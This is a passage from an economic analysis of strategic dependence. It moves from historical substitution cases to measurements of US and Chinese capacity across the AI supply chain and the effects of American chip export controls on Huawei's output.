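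Germany had been similarly lucky with nitrates in the First World War. It needed them for explosives and fertiliser, and had bought most of them from Chile until the British blockade cut off the supply. The chemical company BASF had opened its first plant for making ammonia from the nitrogen in air in 1913, a year before the war. Broadberry and Vonyó call this Haber-Bosch process crucial to German production of explosives and fertiliser. But it did not yield enough for both, and the army's demand for explosives contributed to the poor harvests.

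Synthetic fuel was less successful. Germany had little oil of its own, so before the Second World War it built plants to make fuel from coal. By August 1944, when Germany lost access to Romania's oilfields, Allied bombers were repeatedly attacking these plants. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report (1946), the plants' output fell from 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 17,000 in September. The German army's plans for its December attack in the Ardennes depended on capturing Allied fuel.

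Unlike the ball-bearing factories, the fuel plants were large and hard to disperse, and their output was already a substitute for imported oil. Fuel production also fell much further. Making fuel at home had protected Germany from a naval blockade but left the supply exposed to bombing. Olson accepted that substitution has limits, and thought economic warfare worked best against countries that were poor or lost nearly all of a supply.

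### Germany without Russian gas

In 2021 Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia and had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, economists including Moll and Schularick forecast that an immediate cut-off would reduce German output by 1–3% in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6–12%. The head of BASF warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War, and Germany kept buying Russian gas. Russia then cut supplies sharply in June and stopped the flow through the main pipeline at the end of August.

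The lost Russian gas equalled 41% of Germany's earlier consumption. Extra imports from elsewhere replaced about 33 of those 41 percentage points, and Germans used about 20% less gas, so there was some left to refill storage. Output in energy-intensive industries fell by nearly 20%. BASF, for instance, made less ammonia in Germany and imported more, including from its own plants abroad. Output in other industries barely declined. The economy grew by nearly 2% in 2022 as a whole, but it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated.

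These figures contradict the forecasts of a collapse, but they don't quite prove the low forecast right. The German economy might have grown faster without the cut-off, and critics put the first-year loss at about 4% of GDP. Geerolf argues in *The “Baqaee-Farhi Approach” and a Russian Gas Embargo* (2023) that the low forecast was strongly biased towards finding small effects. Moll and Schularick are also judging their own forecast. Even so, a 4% loss is much closer to their range than to 12%.

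Hassan (2023) notes in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* that forecasts like this assume governments leave price signals and incentives in place. If a government had capped the price of gas for everyone, for instance, firms would have had less reason to save it.

Moll and colleagues also calculate that Germany could have managed without Russian gas from the end of March, ending the winter with its gas storage about 25% full instead of about 65%. If they are right, Russia gained more power from Germany's fear of a cut-off than from the cut-off itself, because that fear made Germany more cautious about sanctions and about supporting Ukraine.

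A crisis over Taiwan would be harder to adjust to than Germany's loss of one fuel supplier, though the German case may still hold lessons for it. Germany could buy the fuel from many other countries, but no other country could soon replace much of Taiwan's output of advanced chips. Taiwan's customers would have to rely mainly on stockpiles and on using fewer chips, and their losses would be much larger.

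### Soviet computers

In the cases so far, time helped the country that lost its supplier, but it helped Soviet computing much less. Soviet engineers designed capable machines in the 1950s and 1960s. The BESM-6 could perform about a million operations a second, which was respectable for its day. Western governments restricted exports of advanced computers and chipmaking equipment to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, so the Soviet Union had to make most of its own.

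In the late 1960s, Soviet leaders decided to base the bloc's main computers on IBM's System/360. Copying a proven design saved effort and let the bloc run Western software. But IBM had announced the System/360 in 1964, and the first Soviet-bloc versions appeared around 1972, when IBM was already selling its successor. If computer performance for a given price doubles every two years, a perfect copy that takes eight years to produce has one-sixteenth the performance of what the leader then sells for the same price. If each later copy also takes eight years, the copier can work for decades without narrowing that gap.

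American rubber makers had to match a product that hardly changed, while the computers that Soviet makers were trying to match kept improving. Soviet makers also could not learn from a copied design how to produce reliable chips in large numbers. Firms in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan copied at first too, but they could buy foreign equipment and license technology, and they sold to foreign customers who would go elsewhere if the chips were poor.

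The Soviet lag in computing had causes besides isolation. Planners rewarded factories for meeting quotas, and customers had little choice of supplier, so the country might have fallen behind even with free access to Western technology. Its isolation was also incomplete, since spies and front companies obtained some Western machines. And the Soviet Union remained a military superpower for decades with inferior computers, although its officers worried about the gap by the 1980s. American chip restrictions raise the same question of how much isolation harms a country, but China has far better factories and a much larger market than the Soviet Union had.

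### When self-sufficiency is worth its cost

The most obvious loss from self-sufficiency is scale. Suppose a factory costs $10 billion over its lifetime, plus $100 for each part it makes. Each part costs $200 if the factory makes 100 million for the world, but $600 if it makes only 20 million for its home country. Self-sufficient countries also lose variety, because a few domestic firms cannot offer every specialised part that the world's suppliers make. As the Soviet case suggests, they can also lose the chance to learn from foreign suppliers, competitors and customers.

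A government can treat the extra cost of producing at home as an insurance premium. If a country spends 1% of GDP a year on an imported input and could make it at home for 50% more, self-sufficiency would cost an extra 0.5% of GDP every year. If losing half the supply for a year would reduce output by 18%, home production is worthwhile when the yearly chance of such a loss is above about 3%. If output would fall by only 1%, the chance would have to be above 50%.

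A stockpile is often cheaper. Half a year's supply would replace the missing half for a full year, at a one-time cost of 0.5% of GDP, plus storage and interest. Stockpiles work well for metals, which keep for decades. They are less useful for AI chips, which new models soon outperform. A stockpile also runs out if the cut-off lasts much longer than planned.

Buying from a second supplier can also provide much of the protection. Clayton and colleagues calculate that when a hegemon withdraws its share, ω, of the supply of a bundle of imports, the bundle's price is multiplied by [1/(1−ω)]^(1/(σ−1)). Here σ measures how easily buyers can switch between different countries' versions of a product, so it can be well above one. For finance, they set σ at 1.78, so the price is multiplied by about 19 if the hegemon controlled 90% of the supply and by about 8 if it controlled 80%. For goods, they set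 σ at 6, and the price rises by 58% at a 90% share and 38% at an 80% share.

They conclude that an alternative supplier with a tenth of the market could help a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. The result assumes that the customer is too small to affect world prices. If the United States or all of Europe turned to the same small supplier at once, that supplier would soon run out of capacity.

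When governments pursue self-sufficiency, they also make it more expensive for one another. In the model, each country that switches to its own producers shrinks the market for producers elsewhere, and every country can end up poorer than if they had all kept trading without threats. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a more limited policy of trade targets just strict enough to prevent coercion. Under such targets, a country would need only enough domestic capacity for most inputs to make a threat fail, which is usually much less than it would need to supply itself.

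## The two countries' capacity, measured step by step

China makes far more manufactured goods than the United States, but the size of its lead depends on how one counts. According to the World Bank, Chinese manufacturers added about $4.7 trillion of value in 2024, roughly 28% of the world total, while American manufacturers added about $2.9 trillion, or 17%. Value added is what remains of a factory's sales after paying for materials, parts and services. Suppose one company makes a motor from scratch and sells it for $40 to a robot maker, which buys nothing else and sells the finished robot for $100. The first company has added $40 of value and the second $60, for a total of $100.

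Gross output adds up all the sales instead, so the motor counts twice and the total is $140. The economist Richard Baldwin calculated in a 2024 column for the Centre for Economic Policy Research that China accounted for about 35% of the world's gross manufacturing output in 2020 and the United States for about 12%. China's lead on this measure was nearly three to one, compared with 1.6 to one for value added in 2024. Gross output exaggerates how much China produces because Chinese factories buy many of their parts from other Chinese factories, but it is a reasonable sign of how dense the country's supplier networks are.

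Adjusting for China's lower prices doubles its GDP relative to America's. If the same adjustment applied to factories, China's manufacturing value added would be 3.2 times America's. That is probably too high, because much of the adjustment comes from cheap rents, haircuts and other services, while machines sell at closer to world prices everywhere. Physical counts avoid this problem. In 2024 Chinese mills made about a billion tonnes of steel, more than 12 times American output, and Chinese plants built about three times as many motor vehicles as American plants. But physical counts don't measure quality, so a wafer of AI processors counts the same as a wafer of thermostat chips.

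The United Nations Industrial Development Organization projected in 2024 that China would account for 45% of world industrial output by 2030 and the United States for 11%. This projection is hard to reconcile with the World Bank's figures, which put China's share at 28% in 2024. To reach 45% by 2030, Chinese manufacturing would have to grow about 13% a year faster than manufacturing elsewhere. If it grew by 6% a year and the rest of the world's by 2%, China's share in 2030 would be about 33%. Different price bases may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

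National totals also combine AI processors with cement and furniture, so a country could have a huge share of world manufacturing and still be unable to make the few things an AI data centre needs.

### An index of eight layers

Rhodium Group divides the AI supply chain into eight layers and estimates how much of the world's supply in each layer comes from the United States, from its partners and from China. The partners are the other members of Rhodium's proposed coalition, which it calls the G7+.

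The analysts multiply each market share by 4 to get a score from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant). For example, G7+ companies supply 83% of the machines that etch circuits into wafers, which gives a score of 3.3. They then average the scores for individual products to get sublayer scores, and average those to get layer scores.

| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
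| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity (phone networks, cables) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The United States leads China clearly in only two layers, cloud infrastructure and applications. In semiconductors it scores about the same as China because the score leaves out chip design, which Rhodium Group itself calls the industry's highest-value segment, and the software engineers use for it. The layer's five sublayers are chipmaking tools, materials, factories for older chips, factories for the most advanced chips, and memory. Nvidia designs chips but has no chip factory, so it adds little or nothing to the American score.

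The zero for the other G7+ countries in cloud infrastructure is also partly a matter of definition. The analysts add up the data centres and spending of individual companies, and the big ones are all American or Chinese, so an Amazon data centre in Ireland counts as American. This makes sense as a measure of who controls the computers, but in a crisis the Irish government would also have some say over them.

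### Why the models come out level

China scores slightly higher than the United States in AI models. But Rhodium Group writes that American developers are using their superior compute to extend their lead. It cites data from the research group Epoch AI in which every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 was American.

The scores for the United States, its partners and China add up to 5.4, so they cannot be shares of one market, which could add up to no more than 4. In this layer, Rhodium Group combines Epoch AI's measure of how well models do on standard tests with each country's share of downloads of open-weight models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them.

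In 2025 Chinese developers had 41% of these downloads and American developers had 31%. On the four-point scale, that is 1.64 for China and 1.24 for the United States. If a country's score for models is a simple average of its results on tests and downloads, both countries scored about 3.8 on the tests, and China's small lead in the layer comes entirely from downloads.

Neither kind of data shows an American lead well. A model several months behind the best one can do nearly as well on a broad set of tests, even if it fails at the hardest and most valuable work. The download figures leave out the leading models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because nobody can download them. Rhodium Group counts the use of AI products under the applications layer, where the G7+ scores 3.0 and China 0.9. If those figures replaced the downloads, the model scores would be about 3.4 for the G7+ and 2.3 for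 China.

Downloads matter because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. But one engineer's automated system may download the same model hundreds of times, so download counts are a rough measure even of adoption. Rhodium Group averages them with test results, which mixes the frontier lead with part of the adoption lead and produces a poor measure of either.

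### What the averages hide

The index gives every sublayer equal weight within its layer. Lithography is one of ten kinds of chipmaking tool, and tools are one of five sublayers, so lithography makes up only 2% of the semiconductor score. G7+ companies have the whole lithography market. If Chinese companies captured half of it, the G7+ score for semiconductors would fall by 0.04, which would barely show in the table. But it would be one of the most important events in the industry's history, because China could then make advanced chips without having to discard so many.

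Rhodium Group does not combine the eight layers into one score. A plain average puts China (1.74) ahead of the United States alone (1.31) but behind the whole G7+ (2.15). The United States would overtake China if semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and models each had more than about 2.6 times the weight of each of the other five layers. Supporters of the AI-first thesis would give those three layers at least that much weight, but supporters of the manufacturing thesis would not, so an average cannot show which thesis is right.

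Averaging also assumes that strength in one layer makes up for weakness in another, which is not true when producers cannot easily replace an input. A country with twice as many data centres as it needs still cannot build a robot without magnets. If no input could be replaced, only the scarcest would matter, and one might compare the countries' lowest scores, which are 0.1 for the United States and 0.6 for China.

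However, that would treat a share of world supply as if it were a degree of self-sufficiency. A country that makes 2% of the world's germanium scores 0.08, even if it uses only 1% and so makes more than it needs. China's 3.0 for critical raw materials could overstate its independence, because Chinese factories use more than half of the world's copper, lithium, nickel, cobalt and graphite. Rhodium Group's scores mainly measure productive capacity. They are less useful for judging how far a country can meet its own needs, and they cannot show how much harm it could do by stopping its exports.

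### Plenty of electricity, too few chips

Rhodium Group calculates that by 2030 China could have enough electricity to power 280 gigawatts of data centres equipped with the best American hardware. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The estimate includes only reliable electricity left over after normal growth in demand and costing no more than $80 per megawatt-hour. It also allows for current delays in obtaining transformers and turbines.

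Much of the spare electricity would come from coal. Rhodium Group says that China has recently added about 100 GW of coal plants a year and that most run well under half the time. Running them more would give data centres a steady supply, and the centres could use cheaper wind, solar and hydroelectric power when it was available.

But Chinese data centres will mostly have to use Chinese chips, which need more power. Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same amount of computing. At that ratio, China's 280 GW could support about as much computing as 110 GW of Nvidia-equipped data centres.

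After this adjustment, China and the United States are close. China scores 1.6 for energy and the United States 0.6. If those scores reflect the same supply estimates, the United States has about 105 GW of electricity for AI. China would have more than two and a half times as much, but could do only about the same amount of computing with it.

This result depends heavily on the factor of 2.5, which comes from systems on sale in 2025. Rhodium Group assumes that the factor will roughly hold until 2030. If the efficiency advantage of Nvidia's chips over Huawei's doubled to a factor of 5, China could power the equivalent of only 56 GW. If Huawei narrowed the gap to 1.5, the figure would be 187 GW.

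China is much further from having enough chips to use all this power. A CloudMatrix system contains 384 chips and draws about 560 kilowatts, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip. On Rhodium Group's most favourable assumptions, Huawei might produce 6 million chips in 2027, which would need only about 9 GW. At that rate, China would take about three decades to make enough chips to use 280 GW.

Extra power plants therefore do little for Chinese AI at present. They would matter a great deal if China learned to make good chips in large numbers, because it could power those chips immediately. American companies, by contrast, can buy chips faster than they can get power for them. Rhodium Group expects delays in permits, grid connections and equipment to limit new power supply through 2030, and thinks advanced nuclear and geothermal plants might relieve the shortage in the following decade.

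### The suppliers of an American data centre

American companies own the AI data centres in the United States and design their chips, but they rely heavily on foreign manufacturing. TSMC makes most of the processors in Taiwan, and it needs lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC.

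The finished processor sits on a base that connects it to the circuit board, and the base contains layers of an insulating film called ABF. The Japanese company Ajinomoto has more than 95% of the market for this film, according to *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, 2026). China makes less than 5% of the film it needs. American chip companies depend on Ajinomoto too, but Japan is an ally of the United States and has little reason to cut them off.

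South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85% of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Micron, the American company that has the rest, has made much of its HBM in Japan and Taiwan. *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026) describes efforts by both Korean companies to reduce their heavy reliance on China for materials and components, and to replace some Chinese tools with Korean and American ones. They were reportedly motivated by the risk of tighter American export controls, not by a Chinese threat to stop selling.

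Some of the power equipment is also foreign. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that imports made up about 80% of the American supply of large power transformers. Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. Buyers cannot shorten the wait for these machines by much by paying more, because the factories are full, but Japanese and South Korean companies are preparing to expand.

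Data centres also contain batteries, which keep the computers running when the grid fails or demand jumps. China's score of 2.7 for battery materials corresponds to about two-thirds of world supply. Data centres are highly exposed to a shortage of germanium, which is used in optical fibre, because a single rack of AI processors can need dozens of times as much fibre as a rack of ordinary servers. A small network of germanium producers in the United States, Canada and Belgium could expand if guaranteed customers and a minimum price. Germanium is such a tiny part of a data centre's cost that the owner could pay many times the usual price, but higher prices would increase production only after companies had built the plants to extract it.

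China has few of these problems with minerals, batteries or transformers, but it still relies on foreign chipmaking tools. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Sherri Wang, 2026) reports that the domestic share of installed tools rose from about 25% in 2024 to about 35% in 2025. Rhodium Group puts foreign companies' share of the Chinese market at about three-quarters, which would leave about a quarter for Chinese companies. The two figures may measure different things. If Chinese tools are cheaper, for instance, their share of machines will be higher than their share of spending.

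Progress has also been uneven. Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, finds that Chinese toolmakers gained market share in 2025 in machines for etching, cleaning, depositing thin layers and implanting ions. Lithography remained one of their weakest areas, and they lost ground in every major category of tools for assembling, testing and packaging chips. An average for the whole industry would be misleading because a factory needs all of these machines.

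### Chinese inputs to American chips

Bringing chip factories to the United States would not by itself end its dependence on other countries. American chipmakers spend about $27 billion a year on equipment and materials, according to figures published in October 2026 by the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) reports that 95% of this spending goes to companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan, but only 68% goes to inputs made or assembled there. The difference is about $7 billion a year.

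Not all of that $7 billion is a weakness. Singapore accounts for a fifth of the world's semiconductor equipment (Yamada, 2026, *Singapore is now a key player in the global chip industry*). Some American toolmakers have large plants there, and Singapore is on good terms with Washington. A war that closed the shipping lanes could still block shipments of machines from those plants, but a hostile government would not be withholding them.

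China supplies a smaller part directly. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials comes from China, which would be at least $1.35 billion of the $27 billion. China also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. The small share by value is not very reassuring, because losing even a cheap input can be very costly if it is hard to replace.

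Counting inputs by where companies assemble them can also miss dependence further back in the supply chain. A Dutch lithography machine would count as European even if all its magnets came from China. Rhodium Group's index has a similar weakness, because it uses the location of a company's headquarters when it lacks data on where the company manufactures.

### The memory shortage of 2026

The shortage of memory chips shows what happens when the AI leader needs much more of a foreign input than the world can make. It was caused by demand rather than by a government cutting off supplies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron moved production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because AI companies were willing to pay for it, so phone and computer makers had less to buy and prices rose.

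*SEMI warns Trump admin against meddling in memory market* (Sherri Wang, 2026) describes the memory shortage as historic. SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply chip factories, warned the American government in July that intervening in prices or production could worsen the shortage. By December, the market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and committed AI orders were taking about half of the available memory capacity (Android Authority, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). IDC expected the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29% in 2026 and shipments to fall by about 14%.

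AI companies got much of the memory by paying more and ordering earlier, while people who wanted cheap phones went without. This supports one part of the AI-first thesis, that a rich leader can buy what it does not make. But the Korean companies were eager to sell, so the shortage is poor evidence of what would happen if a supplier refused.

High memory prices have also helped a Chinese competitor, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which mostly makes ordinary memory and whose revenue has surged. Its share of the world's capacity for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, has risen from 10% in 2024 to more than 16%. The company listed its shares in July 2026 and plans to invest heavily in new factories, including some for HBM. American spending on AI has indirectly helped pay for an industry that American export controls are meant to hold back.

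### Why other assessments disagree

JPMorganChase reached a more favourable conclusion about the United States in May 2026, finding that it has "a meaningful overall lead", though one that is narrower and more fragile than most people think. The bank compared the countries on seven dimensions: policy, hardware, models, finance, energy, social and economic effects, and military and security uses. It placed each one on a scale between American and Chinese advantage by judgement, without a formula.

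JPMorganChase and Rhodium Group differ most sharply on hardware. JPMorganChase considers it the clearest American advantage, while Rhodium Group gives the United States only 0.7 for semiconductors. American companies own most of the world's AI chips and design the best ones, but companies in Asia and Europe do most of the work of making them. Both assessments can be right because JPMorganChase is describing what the United States has now, while Rhodium Group's score is closer to what it could replace if imports stopped. JPMorganChase also includes finance, where it calls the American advantage overwhelming. Rhodium Group has no layer for finance but has one for devices, where the United States scores 0.1.

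The 2023 Hamilton Index from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, is gloomier. It compares countries' value added in ten advanced industries, and China led in seven of them in 2020. The United States led in information services, pharmaceuticals and transport equipment other than cars. Only one of the ten industries consists mainly of software and data, while two are kinds of metalworking, so a country that is strong in AI models and weak in metals will not score well. The data also predate the AI boom. But the index would be more useful than a count of AI chips for judging which country could quickly expand production of drones or machine tools.

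The assessments therefore disagree mainly about which facts matter and whether to count allies' factories as part of American capacity. They can't show who will win, because they measure capacity at one moment and the trends differ between layers. China's share of world production of older kinds of chips rose from about 17% in 2015 to 40% in 2025, and Rhodium Group expects its share of capacity to reach about half by 2030. Meanwhile, American AI companies widened their lead in data centre spending, from five times as much as Chinese AI companies in 2022 and 2023 to ten times as much in 2025.

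Countries with similar scores can also have very different prospects. In 2015 China depended entirely on foreign companies for memory chips, so it would have scored zero, as would many countries that still make none today. China differed from those countries in its large home market, its subsidies and its electronics industry, none of which the score would have included.

A refinery or power plant can run for decades, but newer AI chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years. JPMorganChase argues that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse. The American lead in compute is easier to lose, since companies have to keep buying new chips to maintain it. But China would still need to make or buy better chips to close the gap, rather than just wait for American ones to age.

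## What American restrictions on chips did to Chinese AI

On 7 October 2022, the US Department of Commerce restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. At the time, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. The restrictions created something close to a natural experiment. China, which has the world's largest manufacturing industry, lost its main supplier of the input that AI needs most, and it has had four years to respond.

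The effect of the restrictions is hard to isolate because we can't observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the first rule, so there was also almost no period of the AI boom in which Chinese companies had free access to chips.

### How the rules changed

The 2022 rules limited how fast a chip could do arithmetic and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links. When the Commerce Department tightened the limits a year later, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but fast memory, so it is better at running models than at training them. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) estimates that about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, most of them H800s and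 H20s. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip that year.

In December 2024 Washington also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip there, then told Nvidia in July that it would grant them. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July.

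President Trump made a larger reversal after meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, during a dispute in which China had restricted minerals. He agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20. Washington eased its licensing policy in January 2026 and approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports a limit of 100,000 chips per company, which would allow up to a million in all.

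Few Nvidia H200s reached China, because Beijing now restricted imports. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. Deliveries under Chinese import licences began in August, and several internet companies received about 10,000 chips each. But by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Together they had about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

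Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, or perhaps 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. In mid-November its interim chief executive said shipments had stopped, without giving a reason. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites the researcher Jacob Feldgoise, who thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better American ones. For most of the time since 2022, then, Washington decided how many good chips could legally enter China, but in 2026 Beijing set the tighter limit.

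### What got through

Much of Huawei's recent output contains parts that the rules were meant to block. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a company called Sophgo. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million processors for Huawei's front companies after the controls began. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before the memory restrictions took effect. Smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of Nvidia's better chips.

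Renting computing capacity abroad became more important than smuggling finished chips into China. A Chinese laboratory could use Nvidia's newest processors in a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews, cites a South China Morning Post estimate that this rented capacity equals a million H100s in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. An export lawyer quoted in the report thinks some of that training may have happened abroad.

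In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' renting of advanced AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres, wherever they are, that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for such chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as aligning remote access with the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster gives 19 November as the starting date, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026)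 mentions a 90-day delay. Either way, the rule is too recent to have affected the Chinese models on sale in December.

Renting chips is less secure than owning them, because a rule change can cut off the user's access. Models that run on someone else's computers carry the same risk. Under a June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic, the company's two most advanced models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Customers could not have stockpiled those models as they might a metal. The order did China little harm because Anthropic does not sell there, and it mainly affected customers elsewhere.

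### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. It summarises a longer Epoch AI study of Huawei's plans to 2031. The study's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million.

Epoch AI converts both figures into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's output comes to 23 million H100-equivalents, or 3.9 per chip, and Huawei's to 880,000, or 0.59 per chip. Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips, each about 6.6 times as fast, so its total output is about 26 times Huawei's. Huawei's output is therefore 3.8% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's range.

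The total can be worked out from the amount of memory Huawei could obtain. The older Ascend 910C has about 76% of an H100's computing power, and the new Ascend 950 has about 50%.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
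| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

Foreign HBM supports more than 40% of this compute, and Chinese HBM supports only about 14%. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so most of the second row cannot be repeated. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in two memory distributors' revenue.

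The 950PR is also a compromise. Huawei designed it for reading prompts and saved its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is meant for writing answers. A model reads a user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but works well enough with ordinary memory. It then writes the answer piece by piece, fetching its parameters from memory for each piece, so ordinary memory slows it down.

An even lower estimate, cited by the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1–2% of American output. It comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours export controls. H100-equivalents also leave out software, where Nvidia is well ahead. However, the 950DT may move data to and from its memory about as quickly per dollar as Nvidia's B300. That speed matters more for running models than for training them.

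### Why memory runs short first

Processors are not Huawei's most pressing shortage. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei, it could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year. Huawei needs about 3 million dies to make 1.5 million chips, since each chip contains two.

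HBM is harder to get because making it requires a separate set of skills. The manufacturer must thin memory chips, stack them and join them with very fine connections, and a fault in one layer can spoil the stack. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is only now learning to do this in volume. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT's HBM production will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Huawei has to share this supply with other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba.

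If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output of HBM-based chips would reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI divides that gap into two parts:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute for each gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute (the two multiplied) | about 200 times | about 100 times |

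The gap in memory shrinks quickly as CXMT expands, but the gap in chip performance grows because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. By 2028, another gigabyte of HBM would add much less compute at Huawei than at Nvidia. Memory therefore limits Huawei first, and chip performance becomes a greater limit later.

Chinese chips are slower because of limits in lithography. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should fit about 20% more than its current one. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC is unlikely to increase density much further before 2030, and TSMC will keep improving its own processes.

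Huawei could use larger dies instead, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone processor dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. With the same density of defects, only about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work (0.7 raised to the power of 400/137), and about 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies. The 910C had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them made by TSMC. For the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres. On paper, the 950 does half as much work as an H100 and less than the 910C, although it can also run in a faster, less precise format that the 910C lacks.

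### Where manufacturing strength helps

China's strength in other manufacturing has not removed either limit, because more batteries, motors or phone factories cannot make up for a shortage of lithography machines or HBM. In the substitution formula, the elasticity is very low in the short run.

Huawei links many weak chips with optical connections, and plans systems of 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. These numbers overstate Huawei's advantage, because any two chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's system must share connections. Much of the system's performance depends on software that keeps related work on neighbouring chips.

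Packaging is another Chinese strength. Firms such as JCET have spent decades assembling chips for foreign customers, and the United States leaves many of the tools for bonding chips together unrestricted. Huawei therefore plans to stack layers of a processor, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It began with phone chips in 2026 and expects the first stacked Ascend AI chip in 2030. By 2031 it hopes to match the transistor density of a far more advanced manufacturing process.

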